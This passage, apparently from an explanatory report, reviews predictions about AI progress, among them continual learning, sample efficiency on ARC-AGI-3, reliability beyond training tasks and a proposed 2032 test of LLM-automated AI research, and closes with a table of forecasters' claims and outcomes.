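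A forecaster who posts as Testingthewaters gave about a 75% chance that by 1 February 2026 researchers would produce a small model that performed like GPT-4 but kept updating its weights as it worked, with effectively no limit on context. Shortly before the deadline, the forecaster cited research papers going in that direction but was unsure whether the closest method would scale to GPT-4's level. If the prediction failed, that would be evidence against this kind of learning arriving quickly, but it wouldn't show that AI needs it to reach AGI.

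### Learning from few examples

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI systems need far more practice. ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, but neither LeCun's comparison nor this definition includes a date by which AI should learn that efficiently.

Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which is the median among players from the general public who finished the level. This seems to be strong evidence against LeCun's view, but the comparison counts only experience within the game. Before it saw any of the games, Astra had trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and the human players had years of experience with objects and games.

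LeCun's claim could be about how much practice a trained system needs to pick up something new, and by that measure Astra did better than people in this narrow setting. It could also be about how much experience it takes to build a capable system from nothing, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. Researchers could test that version by training a model on no more language than a child hears and comparing the model with the child on the same tasks.

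### Reliability outside the training environment

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made a more detailed case in March 2025. He predicted that reinforcement learning would make LLMs reliable tools for certain fixed tasks, but that they would fail outside those tasks. He also expected the gains not to spread much beyond areas where answers are easy to check, except for whatever might follow if AI solved mathematics. He expected to become more confident in these predictions by the end of 2025, and thought AGI would take 5 to 15 years.

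The evidence since then is mixed. The Olympiad proofs came four months later, and no program could check them, though people have clear standards for what makes a proof valid. The ARC-AGI-3 games were new to Astra, but they have definite rules and an end. METR's finding that models designed no useful AI evaluations is the kind of failure Ruthenis predicted. TNW also cites tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, in which Astra's hallucination rate was 51%. That is much lower than its predecessor's 92%, but still too high for Astra to be reliable.

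Sceptics argue that developers can train on any benchmark a program can score, while tests that are hard to score rarely become benchmarks. The record of benchmarks that AI has beaten could therefore exaggerate how general the progress is. Some have suggested testing whether AI can earn money on freelance sites or complete a remote university degree without help. These tests are closer to real work, but a degree takes a person years, and an AI model would be out of date by the time it finished one.

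### If AI research is not automated by 2032

One commenter in these debates said that if LLMs haven't fully automated AI research by 2030–2032, that should be strong evidence that AI needs a new paradigm. The commenter's reasoning is that LLMs will have had their best chance by about then, because companies will have used up the text that is easy to collect and will have to build new chip factories before they can keep increasing computing power as fast.

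A missed deadline would be stronger evidence against LLMs if believers in them had been more confident about the date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that LLMs can fully automate AI research, and a 70% chance that, if they can, they will do so by the end of 2032. If they haven't by then, the 50% should fall to 23%. If the 70% had been 95%, the 50% should fall to less than 5%. Believers who want this to count as a test should therefore state now how likely LLMs are to succeed by the end of 2032, assuming they can succeed at all.

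The test would also be weaker if something other than the technology caused the delay. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown in research. An agreed slowdown could push automation past 2032 even if LLMs were capable of it. If automation comes in time, forecasters could still argue about whether an LLM did it. Ruthenis, for instance, allows that the missing piece might be only a slight change to the LLM architecture.

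### The record so far

Optimists and sceptics have both made failed predictions. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collects predictions about AI each year and checks the old ones. Most of those that came due in 2025 had overestimated progress, but she warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

She herself made the opposite mistake. In 2023 she posed a puzzle about repeated words and predicted that LLMs in 2025 would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later wrote that she had underestimated LLMs, especially reasoning models. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, by July 2025. He thought other people's forecasts were too high.

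Whether some forecasts failed also depends on their wording. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false, but her readers disagreed about whether to count lines of code or economically useful work, and at which companies. Elon Musk's forecasts were vaguer. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and in 2025 he said AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive by the end of 2026.

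In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who is usually considered an optimist about AI progress, predicted that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days for roughly two years and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. His forecast was too cautious. In November 2026 the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and had reached a working week.

| Claim | Author | Test | Outcome | Changed position? |
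|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs are a dead end for AGI | Chollet | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 scored 75.7% and 87.5% | Partly: praised o3 but classed it as a new method |
| AI will need many more actions than people | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong for Astra | Yes |
| Under 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano | Olympiad, 2022–2025 | Two models reached gold in 2025 | Accepted the loss; had promised to shorten his timelines |
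| AI will score 30% on MATH by July 2025 | Wei | MATH | Far too low | Yes |
| LLMs will still fail at easy word puzzles in 2025 | Taylor | Puzzles like her 2023 prompt | Wrong, by her own judgement | Yes |
| No system will do more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Marcus | Tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage | Correct | No reason to |
| AI will write 90% of code by September 2025 | Amodei | Share of code | Wrong, though the measure is disputed | Not known |
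| AI will be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Musk | None specified | Mostly wrong | No: made a bolder claim for 2026 |
| An OpenAI reasoning model will probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 (60%) | Aidan McLaughlin | Seven famous problems in mathematics, one already solved | Wrong | Not known |
| Time horizons will double about every 170 days | Greenblatt | METR's tasks | Too slow so far | Not known |
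| A small model that keeps learning will match GPT-4 by February 2026 (75%) | Testingthewaters | Such a model | None to show shortly before the deadline | Not known |
| LLMs cannot handle large webs of unfamiliar facts | Byrnes | Long work in one setting | Open, no deadline | No |
| AI learns far less efficiently than people | LeCun | Learning to drive, for example | Open; Astra beat people within small games | No |
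| LLM gains will not spread far beyond easily checked tasks | Ruthenis | Tasks outside the training environment | Mixed | Not known |
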